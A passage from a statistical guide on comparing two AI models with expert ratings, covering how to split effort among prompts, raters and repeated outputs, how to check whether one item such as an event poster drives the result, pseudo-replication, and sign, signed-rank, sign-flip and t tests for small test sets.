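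Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. A perfect model labels it toxic 60% of the time, and a poor one 50% of the time. With one human answer and one model answer, the perfect model disagrees with the human 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and the poor one 50% of the time, so they look almost the same. With hundreds of answers, the perfect model's distribution matches the human one, while the poor model's is visibly different. A measure that compares whole distributions therefore needs many responses per item to be informative. An average rating doesn't have this problem, because even a single rating is an unbiased estimate of the experts' average.

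The number of responses per item also means something different in these studies, where 100 responses per item means 100 human answers and 100 answers from each model. Raising the number reduces noise from variation in the models' outputs as well as noise from raters. Having thirty experts look at the same two posters would reduce only the rater noise.

The results are less one-sided for measures closer to the office's. Homan and colleagues found that more items were better than more responses when they counted the items on which each model was closer to the human answers. Small changes in the scores rarely change which model wins an item, so extra responses add little. For a similar count, Pandita and colleagues found that the best number of responses ranged from 1 to 80 across the real data sets. The best design also depended on whether they used confidence intervals or significance tests.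 For toxic comments, comparing full distributions gave the narrowest interval with five responses per item rather than 120.

Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that more items are generally better for matching a majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. They also say that the usual one to five raters are often not enough. Using more raters makes sense when testing whether a model reflects how people disagree about toxicity, and it would also help an office find out whether a poster will divide its audience. To find out whether experts prefer B's work on average, the office needs more prompts rather than more raters.

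Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to generative models by simulating the ratings that each model's outputs receive. The simulation would have to let model B do better on some prompts and worse on others, or it would again underestimate the value of new prompts. Neither team tested its recommendations on newly collected ratings, and Pandita and colleagues say that doing so was beyond their budget.

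### Repeated outputs

So far, aᵢ has combined B's true advantage on a prompt with the luck of the two outputs that the experts happened to see. If each model answers each prompt K times and all the experts judge all K pairs, the two separate:

Var(d̄) = item variance / N + output variance / (NK) + rater variance / R + residual variance / (NR)

The item variance is smaller here than before because it no longer includes variance from the outputs. Suppose the earlier item variance of 1.0 was 0.5 from the prompts and 0.5 from the outputs. With ten prompts, the output term is 0.050 for one output per model, 0.017 for three and 0.005 for ten. Some of the residual also shrinks because experts' lapses of attention average out over several pairs, but the part due to an expert's settled view of how to answer a particular prompt remains.

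Judging every extra pair is expensive, and there is a cheaper way to get part of the benefit. Generating outputs usually costs little compared with an hour of an expert's time, so each of the three experts can judge a different pair of outputs for the same prompt. The output variance is then divided by three without any extra judgments. These are the options with three experts:

| Design | Judgments | Standard error |
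|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, all experts see the same pair | 30 | 0.43 |
| 10 prompts, each expert sees a different pair | 30 | 0.39 |
| 10 prompts, all experts see three pairs | 90 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| 30 prompts, one expert for each | 30 | 0.34 |
| 30 prompts, all experts see one pair | 90 | 0.29 |

The range in the third row depends on how much of the residual shrinks. Even at its best, this design is only as precise as using thirty new prompts, which takes a third as many judgments. Each new prompt also adds a new output, so it reduces both the item and output terms. If new prompts are easy to obtain, repeating old ones is a poor use of expert time for supporting a general claim.

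If the claim concerns only the ten prompts, the item term drops out. The standard error would then be 0.24 if all thirty experts saw the same pairs, and 0.10 if every expert saw a different pair.

Averaging the scores of several outputs still estimates how good a first output is on average. Using only the best of several outputs instead measures how the models compare when a person has time to choose. If every expert sees a different pair, their disagreements can come from either the outputs or their tastes, so the office needs some experts to rate the same pairs if it wants to measure agreement.

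### How much outputs vary

Repeated outputs are much more useful in tests with automatic scoring. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) ≈ 4%

Comparing two such models as if they had taken separate tests multiplies this by √2, so a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging over many answers lowers that threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes much of the variation between problems and averaging removes most of the variation between answers.

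The gain can be even larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on a test of fixing real software bugs. The standard error from variation between answers to the same problem was about six times the standard error from variation between problems. Averaging 36 answers per problem would make the two equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

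However, the balance depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words. On another programming test, variation between answers to the same question was larger at a temperature of 0.8, while variation between questions was larger at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. An office can't just lower the temperature to make the test more precise, because that may change the quality of the work. It should test the models with the settings it will use.

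Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured output variation on a task without right answers. They asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and collected 100 responses for each combination. Software scored how original the ideas were on average, and the researchers also counted them. They divided the variance of the scores like this:

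| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt together | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

These percentages can make output variation seem less important than it is in a paired comparison. Such a comparison is meant to find the difference between models, and the effect of a prompt on all models cancels out, which leaves the last two rows as noise. For originality, these two rows are nearly equal, close to the even split assumed above. For the number of ideas, repeated sampling causes about three times as much noise as differences in how the prompts suit each model.

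Prompt wording (the third row) also had large effects on individual models. Grok 4.1 ranked first when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh with other wordings. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every wording. Even with 100 responses, a test that used only one wording could have made Grok look like the best model or one of the worst.

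### From automatic scores to expert ratings

Splitting the variance into items and outputs works for any kind of score, but the proportions in these studies may not carry over to expert ratings. Wang's data came from tests of correctness, where a small change in the output often makes a large difference in score. A program with one wrong line scores 0 and a nearly identical correct one scores 1, while an expert might rate them 5 and 6 out of 7. Output variation could therefore look more important in these tests than it would in ratings.

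The prompts in these studies are also more alike. HumanEval consists entirely of short programming problems, and Haase and colleagues used ten wordings of a single task. The office's test includes posters, recipes and contracts, which have much less in common, so its item variation is probably larger. The creativity scores also average over all the ideas in a response, from about 14 for one model to over 150 for another, which removes some of the variation between responses. A serious error in a legal memo isn't averaged out in this way.

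Experts' ratings vary with their individual tastes for particular items, a source of noise that automatic scores of correctness mostly lack. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between the faces accounted for 26% of the variance, raters' tendencies to rate high or low overall for 15%, individual tastes for particular faces for 33%, and error for the remaining 26%. If experts' tastes in posters vary this much, the residual term will be large, and averaging over outputs will increase precision much less than it did on HumanEval.

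An office should measure how much outputs vary on its own prompts before paying experts to judge many repeated outputs. It could have models A and B each answer five prompts twice, then ask the same experts to judge both pairs of answers to each prompt. If the experts prefer A in one pair and B in the other on several prompts, a single output per prompt is too unreliable for comparing the models.

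To calculate this, Wang recommends taking the variance among the answers to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Many researchers instead run the whole test several times and look at how much the final score varies, which wastes information. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from whole runs was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual questions.

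### Choosing what to buy next

To choose between another prompt, another expert and another output, the office needs rough values for the variances. It can get most of them from a pilot in which several experts judge the same items:

1. Put the differences in a table with a row for each item and a column for each expert.
2. From each entry, subtract its row average and its column average, and add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by (N − 1)(R − 1). This estimates the residual variance.
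3. Take the variance of the row averages and subtract the residual variance divided by R. This estimates the item variance, including the outputs.
4. Take the variance of the column averages and subtract the residual variance divided by N. This estimates the rater variance.

Negative variance estimates count as zero. With only three experts, the estimate of rater variance is very imprecise, so it helps to try several values.

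The office should then drop any term that its claim doesn't need, such as the item term if it cares only about these prompts. The best addition is the one that would reduce the variance of the mean the most per hour of work, which the office can calculate for each option.

With ten prompts and three experts, the variance is 0.183. Adding an eleventh prompt takes three more judgments and lowers the variance by 0.0136, or 0.0045 per judgment. Adding a fourth expert, who has to judge all ten prompts, lowers it by 0.0208, or 0.0021 per judgment. Another prompt therefore reduces the variance about twice as much per judgment as another expert. With 100 prompts and three experts, a fourth expert reduces it about twice as much per judgment as another prompt.

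These figures leave out the time needed to prepare prompts. If a judgment takes an hour, adding the eleventh prompt is still the better choice as long as preparing it takes less than about three and a half hours. Past requests from the office's files would easily meet that limit, but a realistic task with reference files might not.

Preparation time also affects how many experts should judge each prompt, if they don't all have to judge everything. For a panel of fixed size that shares the work evenly, the best number per prompt is

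k = √[(residual variance / item variance) × (hours to prepare a prompt / hours per judgment)]

With the variances above and one hour per judgment, the best number of experts per prompt is about 1.2 when a prompt takes an hour to prepare. When a prompt takes four hours, the number is about 2.4, so two or three experts should judge each one. When prompts take almost no time to prepare, one expert per prompt is enough, except for the few prompts that experts share to check agreement.

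## Checking whether one example decides the result

Before the office pays for more prompts, it should check how much its result depends on any one of the ten it has. The first checks need only the existing ratings, and the later ones need new outputs and new prompts.

### Plotting every item

A useful plot shows the ten differences from lowest to highest, with a line at zero and each expert's difference as a small dot beside the average. The dots help because an average of 4 could mean that all three experts rated B's poster four points higher, or that two rated it six points higher and the third saw no difference.

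*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025), a post on the blog Data Colada, recommends a similar plot for psychology experiments. The plot includes a line showing the results we would expect if the true effect were the same for every item. The line slopes upwards because chance alone makes some items come out higher than others, just as five people who each flip a coin 20 times probably won't all get exactly ten heads.

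For the invented comparison, we can calculate such a line from how much the experts disagree. With the residual variance of 1.5 assumed earlier, the average of three experts varies around the true difference with a variance of 0.5. Suppose the true difference is 0.60 on every item and the outputs don't vary. The ten results, in order, would then average the values in the last column:

| Item | Observed difference | Expected from rater variation alone |
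|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| Product photograph | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| Contract translation | −0.33 | 0.14 |
| Legal memo | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cover letter | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Recipe | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| News summary | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Data chart | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Slide deck | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Event poster | 4.00 | 1.69 |

If the experts' disagreement were the only source of variation, the highest of the ten would exceed 2.6 in only about one test in forty, so disagreement is a poor explanation for the poster's result. The other nine vary less than disagreement alone would produce (their variance is 0.31), so they give no reason to think that B is especially good at slide decks or bad at floor plans.

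Plots like this can also reveal that an item measures something unintended. Simonsohn reanalysed a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if the wrongdoing was intentional. The study used 20 pairs of scenarios and reported only the overall averages, which supported that hypothesis. The plot showed no such effect for nearly half the pairs. In the pair with the largest effect, a man cut himself either to deal with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the intentional cutting to get him help, rather than to punish him. At the other extreme, a woman surprised her husband with opera tickets, which isn't wrongdoing. Simonsohn says these explanations are guesses, but making them required seeing the results for individual pairs.

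An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In another study, participants who chose task partners from photographs picked Black partners about equally often in expansive and constricted poses (22% and 23%). The researchers concluded that the pose made no difference. But participants chose one of the men 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one, and about half of the individual effects were significant. Simonsohn couldn't look for the reason because the researchers didn't share the photographs. An office that keeps every prompt and output can investigate an odd result later.

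*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025), the paper behind the post, argues that researchers are unlikely to detect confounds if they report only averages. According to the post, five to ten carefully chosen items can be more than enough in many experiments, because the aim should be to check that an effect has the supposed cause. That may be true of an experiment with a specific hypothesis, but the office also wants to know how large B's lead will be on next year's requests, and ten items would estimate that very imprecisely.

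### Leaving out one item at a time

In a leave-one-out analysis, one recomputes the result without each item in turn. The mean without item i is

d̄₋ᵢ = (n d̄ − dᵢ) / (n − 1)

so leaving it out changes the mean by (d̄ − dᵢ) / (n − 1). For the poster, this is (0.60 − 4) / 9 = −0.38.

| Item left out | Mean | Standard deviation | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Legal memo, cover letter or recipe | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
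| News summary or data chart | 0.59 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Product photograph or contract translation | 0.70 | 1.34 | 1.58 |
| Slide deck | 0.56 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Floor plan | 0.74 | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| Event poster | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.21 |

B stays ahead whichever item we leave out, but the poster accounts for two thirds of its total advantage. B's mean lead falls to 0.22 without the poster and stays between 0.56 and 0.74 when we leave out any other single item.

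T is a poor guide to which item matters. Leaving out the poster shrinks both the mean and the standard deviation, so T falls only to 1.21, the same value as when the slide deck is left out. Judging by T alone, a reader would think the two items were equally important.

If A had won the poster by four points instead, and the other nine results had stayed the same, the ten differences would sum to −2 and A would lead by 0.20.

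Leaving out one item at a time can miss the effect of two unusual items, because removing one leaves the other in place. We can also count how many items we must remove to reverse the result. Here we must remove four (the poster, slide deck, news summary and data chart), after which the remaining differences sum to −1/3.

Trying every possible subset is impractical with thousands of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method for leaderboards. It estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in every 50,000, could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench rankings were much more robust, which Huang and colleagues think is probably because MT-Bench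 uses expert raters and carefully constructed prompts.

Rankings are more sensitive to individual votes when the models' scores are close. If the top two are almost tied, a couple of valid votes can decide which comes first, so a fragile ranking doesn't mean the influential votes are wrong. The method is still useful because it identifies which votes to inspect.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

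The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the number of items is even. A trimmed mean leaves out an equal number of the highest and lowest values before averaging. Both limit the influence of extreme values without anyone having to decide which items are suspicious.

| Average | Observed | If A had won the poster by four points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.20 | How much would B gain per request, over all requests? |
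| Median | 0.33 | 0.33 | How far ahead is B on a middling request? |
| Mean without the highest and lowest item | 0.33 | 0.13 | How much would B gain per request, apart from the extremes? |

The mean is the right choice if large differences matter in proportion to their size. An office that sends posters straight to the printer should count a terrible one heavily, because it would get printed. If someone checks every poster and can quickly replace a bad one, the median may be closer to what the office cares about. But a model that is slightly better on nine requests and ruins the tenth has the better median, even if the tenth is an important document such as a contract.

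The gap between 0.60 and 0.33 is a sign that the mean depends on a few large differences.

### Finding the cause

The office should first read the prompt, both posters and any comments from the experts. It may find a simple fault, such as a missing attachment or a font that didn't load when the experts opened A's file. It should read a few ordinary items just as carefully, because someone who examines only the odd one will tend to find something wrong with it.

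The next step is to rerun the prompt with the same settings and have experts rate the new posters without knowing which model made them. The gap will probably shrink even if it is partly real, because the office picked this item as the most extreme of ten, and extreme results are usually due in part to luck. The new posters therefore give a fairer estimate of the gap than the original pair.

A few good posters from A don't prove that its bad first poster was a fluke. If A fails on one poster in five, a set of five new posters will include no failures about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a set of ten about a tenth of the time. Failing on one poster in five is a real weakness, even though most of A's posters are fine.

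If the gap persists, the office can reword the prompt while asking for the same poster. Suppose the original asked for a "3 mm bleed", a printer's term for the extra margin that gets trimmed off, and A drew dripping ink. Asking for "a 3 mm margin for trimming" might remove most of the gap. Prompt wording can have a large effect, as it did for Grok 4.1 in Haase and colleagues' study of creative tasks.

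Finally, the office needs at least one more prompt from the same category, preferably several. It should draw these at random from its files of real requests for other events. If it writes a new prompt to test its theory about A, it may repeat the same peculiarity.

| What happens | Likely explanation | What it means for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a file was broken | Faulty item | Repair it and run both models again |
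| The gap disappears with new outputs | An accident of sampling | The first pair exaggerated B's lead; average over several outputs |
| The gap persists, but disappears with other wordings | Peculiar wording | B's lead matters only if staff write requests this way |
| The gap survives rewording, but not a change of event | Peculiar task | B is better at this poster, and perhaps at others that share its unusual feature |
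| The gap persists on several other posters | Strength of B or weakness of A | B may well be better at posters; a firm claim needs a larger sample |

These explanations can also combine. A may be somewhat worse at posters and also have produced an unusually bad output. The gap would then fall from 4 to perhaps 1.5 with new outputs and stay there with new prompts.

Rewriting items carries its own risk, because a researcher who can revise them after a failure could keep revising until the effect returns. Shafir's *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later* responds to a failed attempt to repeat some of the author's 1993 findings with the original materials. Over three decades, several of the attributes had gone from seeming good to seeming bad, or the reverse, and updated versions reproduced the findings. This explanation is plausible, but the office should guard against the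 risk by writing all its rewordings before running any of them and counting every result.

### Why deleting an item is unsafe

If one request in ten produces a gap like this, the poster is a fair part of the sample, and reporting only the other nine items would leave out information the office needs.

Deleting examples also lets people reach the answer they want. Suppose someone who prefers B drops the poster as an outlier, which looks like a concession because B won it. They then drop the floor plan because few people would ask a generative model for one, and the contract translation because the source text was ambiguous. B's mean lead falls from 0.60 to 0.43, but T rises from 1.46 to 2.71, so the result looks much more reliable. Each reason sounds fair, but the last two might not have occurred to anyone if A had lost those items.

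Deleting even one example can matter. Suppose the models are equally good and the ten differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The lowest difference is on average 1.54s below the mean, so deleting it raises the mean of the rest by 1.54s/9 = 0.17s. The standard error is 0.32s, so the deletion shifts the mean in B's favour by about half a standard error. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* warns that researchers who exploit such freedom in exclusions and other choices can make even impossible outcomes significant.

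### Exclusion rules to fix beforehand

Rules that the office writes before seeing any ratings avoid most of this problem. They should concern defects that somebody can recognise without knowing who won:

- The prompt lacks a file or fact that the task requires.
- The request falls outside the population in the written claim, or duplicates another item.
- The experts received a damaged file, or the output revealed which model made it.
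- A service failure prevented an output from arriving. The office should say how many times it will retry, and should treat a refusal by the model as an output with the lowest rating.

Someone who hasn't seen the ratings should apply the rules to all ten items. If the office has to drop an item, it should drop both models' outputs and use the next request in the same category from a randomly ordered reserve list, so that every category stays in the test.

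Rules based on the size of the result are less useful. A common one excludes anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, but with ten items it can never exclude anything. An extreme item inflates the standard deviation too, so the largest possible distance is

(n − 1) / √n = 9 / 3.16 = 2.85 standard deviations

The poster is at 2.61 standard deviations. A limit of two would remove it, but would also remove a real difference of the same size. If the office wants extreme values to have less influence, choosing the median or a trimmed mean in advance is simpler.

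Even a sensible exclusion limits the cases a result applies to. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* makes this point about excluding participants, and it also applies to prompts. The office planned to leave out requests containing confidential client data, and those requests may include its most difficult legal memos.

### When the whole set is unusual

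None of the calculations on existing ratings can show whether the items as a whole favour one model. Research on the "risky shift" had this problem for years. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked people how much risk an imagined person should take in a series of dilemmas, then had small groups discuss each dilemma and agree on an answer. The groups usually recommended more risk than their members had alone.

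Stoner's participants were all male graduate students of industrial management, who might not have wanted to seem timid in front of each other. *The Risky Shift*, a practical exercise for students, describes how Wallach, Kogan and Bem therefore repeated the experiment with different people in 1962. They found the same shift, and it was still there two to six weeks later. They suggested that people feel less personal responsibility for the outcome when they are in a group. Explaining the shift became a major topic in social psychology.

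But Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) point out in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that almost all of this research used a single set of dilemmas, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Discussion made groups more cautious on other dilemmas, such as whether a father of two with no savings should sell his life insurance to buy a speculative stock.

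The choice of items had also made a mistaken theory look convincing. *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts* (Jagau and Offerman, 2018) explains that diffusion of responsibility could account for risky shifts but not for the cautious ones that later studies regularly found. In the paper's own experiment, which used simple gambles instead of the old dilemmas, risky and cautious shifts were equally common. People mostly moved towards whatever the majority of their group preferred.

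Westfall and colleagues recommend that anyone repeating such a study use new but comparable items, either alone or with the original ones. So it would not be enough for the office to have three more experts rate the same twenty outputs. A colleague who hasn't seen the results should draw ten new requests, one of each kind, and the office should first look at the mean for these new requests separately from the original 0.60.

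## Choosing a significance test for a handful of items

The office has ten average differences between A and B, but each average comes from three experts, so it also has thirty individual ones. Suppose they are these:

| Item | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| News summary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Product photograph | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
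| Slide deck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cover letter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Floor plan | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Data chart | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Contract translation | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Event poster | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Before running any test, the office has to decide whether n is 30 or 10.

### Thirty ratings or ten items

If all thirty differences were independent, their standard deviation of 1.33 would give a standard error of 1.33/√30 = 0.24. T would be 0.60/0.24 = 2.47, and the p-value about 0.02. If the office first averages the three experts' differences for each item, the mean is still 0.60, but the standard error is 0.41, T is 1.46 and the p-value is 0.18.

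For a claim about new prompts, 0.18 is the right answer. The three 4s in the last row all come from one pair of posters made for the same request. They are good evidence that B's poster was better, but a fourth expert who also gave it a 4 would tell the office nothing about how B handles other requests.

The first calculation is pseudo-replication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, illustrates the error with bags of maple leaves on the bottom of a lake. To test whether leaves rot at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres, a researcher puts eight bags at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is legitimate, but it can only show that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert found pseudo-replication in 48% of the ecological field experiments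 that used significance tests.

In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) distinguishes two problems that pseudo-replication causes. The first concerns degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread. In Lazic's example, researchers test ten rats on three days each and compare a treated group with a control group. They get a T of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.045, based on 28 degrees of freedom. But ten rats in two groups provide only eight degrees of freedom, and with eight, the same T has a p-value of 0.069.

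The second is false precision, because the standard error is too small. This matters more for the office. Correcting only the degrees of freedom, from 29 to 9, would raise the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.035. The rest of the increase to 0.18 comes from the larger standard error.

The correlation between ratings of the same item is about 0.86 here, mostly because of the poster. With three ratings per item, Lee's formula for correlated judgments makes the variance of the mean 1 + 2 × 0.86 = 2.7 times what the formula for independent ratings gives, so the thirty ratings are worth about eleven independent ones. With normally distributed differences and a correlation this high, the test on thirty ratings would give a false positive roughly a quarter of the time instead of 5%.

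The p-value of 0.02 isn't right for a claim about only these ten prompts either. The items are then fixed, so the relevant spread is the disagreement within items, which has a variance of 0.27. If the experts' judgments are otherwise independent, the standard error is √(0.27/30) = 0.09 and T is 6.4. That would be very strong evidence that similar experts would also prefer B's outputs on average, but only for the outputs these experts saw. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes a similar point about repeated measurements of the same mouse, which can raise the false positive rate when researchers want to learn about more than that mouse.

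Repeated wordings of a prompt cause the same problem as repeated ratings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asks each question in six wordings but counts it as one independent unit. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much this can matter with mathematics problems made from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

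Pseudo-replication can easily determine whether a result is significant. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) reports the same comparison with and without it. The differences were significant when 90 pairs were counted as independent, an analysis the paper labels "not evidence", but not when the results were grouped into the units that really were independent.

### Four tests on the ten averages

All the tests below use the ten averages and assume the items are independent. They differ in their other assumptions and in how much they use the size of each difference.

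The paired t-test is the usual choice for ratings:

1. Divide the mean difference by its standard error. Here T = 0.60/0.41 = 1.46.
2. Compare T with the t distribution with n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom. It has heavier tails than the bell curve because a standard deviation estimated from ten items is itself uncertain.

The p-value is 0.18, compared with 0.15 under the normal distribution. For significance at the 5% level, T must exceed 2.26 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval for B's lead is 0.60 ± 2.26 × 0.41, or −0.33 to 1.53.

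The t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which the event poster makes doubtful. A single extreme item tends to make the test conservative, because it increases the standard deviation along with the mean. A bigger win for B can therefore give weaker evidence in its favour. If B had won the poster by six points instead of four, T would have fallen to 1.33, whereas a win of only one point would have given a T of 1.65.

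The sign test needs only the direction of each difference:

1. Drop any ties and count the items that each model won. B won seven and A won three.
2. Work out how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven in either direction.

For ten items, the p-value is

2 × (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 = 0.34

The sign test is valid whatever the distribution of the differences, provided that the models are equally likely to win each item when there is no real difference. But it counts B's four-point win on the poster the same as its one-third-point win on the memo. It also doesn't protect against pseudo-replication. B won thirteen, lost four and tied thirteen of the thirty comparisons between individual ratings, and a sign test that treats these as independent gives a p-value of 0.049.

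The signed-rank test, also known as the Wilcoxon test, uses the order of the differences as well:

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and give tied values their average rank. The five differences of one third each get rank 3, the three of two thirds get 7, the slide deck gets 9 and the poster gets 10.
2. Add up the ranks of the items that A won: 3 + 3 + 7 = 13. B's ranks add up to 42.
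3. Go through all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the ranks, and count those that are at least as lopsided.

There are 182 of these, so the p-value is 182/1,024 = 0.18. Some software uses a normal approximation when there are ties, but this approximation is best avoided with so few items. The poster gets rank 10 whether B wins it by four points or by six, so the exact margin has no effect. The test does assume that if the models don't differ, the score differences are symmetrical around zero, so a two-point win for A is as likely as a two-point win for B.

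The sign-flip test makes the same assumption but keeps the actual differences:

1. Calculate the sum of the differences, which is 6.
2. Flip the signs of the ten differences in all 1,024 possible ways and calculate the sum each time.
3. Count the sums that are at least 6 or at most −6.

If it makes no difference which model is called A and which B, each of the ten differences could equally well have had the opposite sign. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs, 176 give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.17. For larger test sets, a computer can try a few thousand random combinations instead of all of them.

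The sign-flip test also shows that the poster proves little by itself. The other nine differences can add up to at most 4⅔ in either direction, so the sum can't reach 6 unless B wins the poster. The p-value therefore depends on how often the other nine would favour B at least as much as they did.

The office should use the t-test or the sign-flip test, because its written claim is about the mean rating. The sign test would suit a claim that B wins most requests. The office should choose the test before seeing the results, because someone who runs all four tests and reports the lowest p-value will too often report a difference that isn't real.

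None of these tests can detect a problem that doesn't appear in the sample. Suppose B is rated a third of a point higher than A on 90% of requests and three points lower on the other 10%, so the two models have the same average rating. A random sample of ten requests has a 35% chance of including none of the requests where B is worse. B would then win all ten items, and the sign, signed-rank and sign-flip tests would each give a p-value of 0.002. We could correctly conclude that B wins most requests, but not that its average rating is higher.

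### The smallest possible p-value

With few items, even the best possible result may not be significant. The most extreme outcome of a sign test is that one model wins everything, and its two-sided p-value is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Items, all won by the same model | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

The signed-rank and sign-flip tests have the same minimum p-values. With one item per category, every category's p-value is 1, regardless of the ratings or how many experts agree. A category needs at least six items before any of these tests can reach the 5% level.

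The t-test has no such limit, but this isn't an advantage. Suppose the office tests two event posters and B scores exactly one point higher on each. The standard deviation of the differences is then zero, so T is infinite and the p-value is zero. Ratings on a seven-point scale often coincide, so this could easily happen by chance. With two or three items, the t-test's p-value depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality, which can't be checked with so few items.

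Separate tests for ten categories also require a correction. If the models don't differ in any category and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a category needs a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005. If the same model wins every item in a category, eight items give a p-value of 0.0078 and nine give 0.0039. Each category therefore needs at least nine items, so the whole test set needs at least ninety, and many more for good power.

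*Minimal Superior Penalties* uses Holm's method, which is slightly less strict and protects equally well against false alarms. With ten categories, the method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The first four comparisons still need nine unanimous items each, and the fifth needs eight.

If the office makes one main claim about the overall mean and only describes the results for each category, it needs no correction.

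### Pass-or-fail scores

Some evaluations score each output as a pass or a fail, and the score is then the share of items a model passes. A win rate has the same form. The simple 95% interval for a share p̂ is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

Bowyer and colleagues tested this interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, where the true pass rate was known. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often still.

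Much of the failure comes from drawing the true pass rate evenly from 0 to 1, which makes every number of passes equally likely. If a model passes all the items or none of them, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which can't contain the true rate. With ten items, this happens for two of the eleven possible results, so the intervals contain the true rate at most 9/11 (82%) of the time. With three items, they contain it at most half the time.

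The bootstrap fails for the same reason. It draws many new sets of items from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and uses the spread of the resulting scores as the interval. But if a model passed all ten items, every new set contains only passes, so the interval has zero width.

Two other intervals did well. The Wilson interval includes every possible rate p for which the observed share isn't surprising:

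|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

It calculates the standard error from the possible rate instead of the observed share, so the width doesn't shrink to zero when a model wins everything. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one win and one loss to the data. These are the intervals for B's win rate with ten items:

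| Method | 7 wins out of 10 | 10 wins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 39% to 89% | 72% to 99.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval instead.

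The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat because they drew the true rates from its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried other distributions, such as one representing models that usually do well. Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the simple formula, and often better.

They also compared two models on the same pass-or-fail items, and the non-Bayesian intervals again contained the true difference much too rarely when there were few items. An exact test is still easy, because the office can discard the items that both models pass or both fail and run a sign test on the rest.

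For ratings, the t distribution is a simpler solution to part of the problem. Bowyer and colleagues used 1.96, from the normal distribution, throughout. With ten normally distributed differences, an interval based on 1.96 contains the true mean about 92% of the time, and with three, only 81%. Using the t distribution's value instead raises this to exactly 95%, as long as the differences are normal.

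### What a prior contributes

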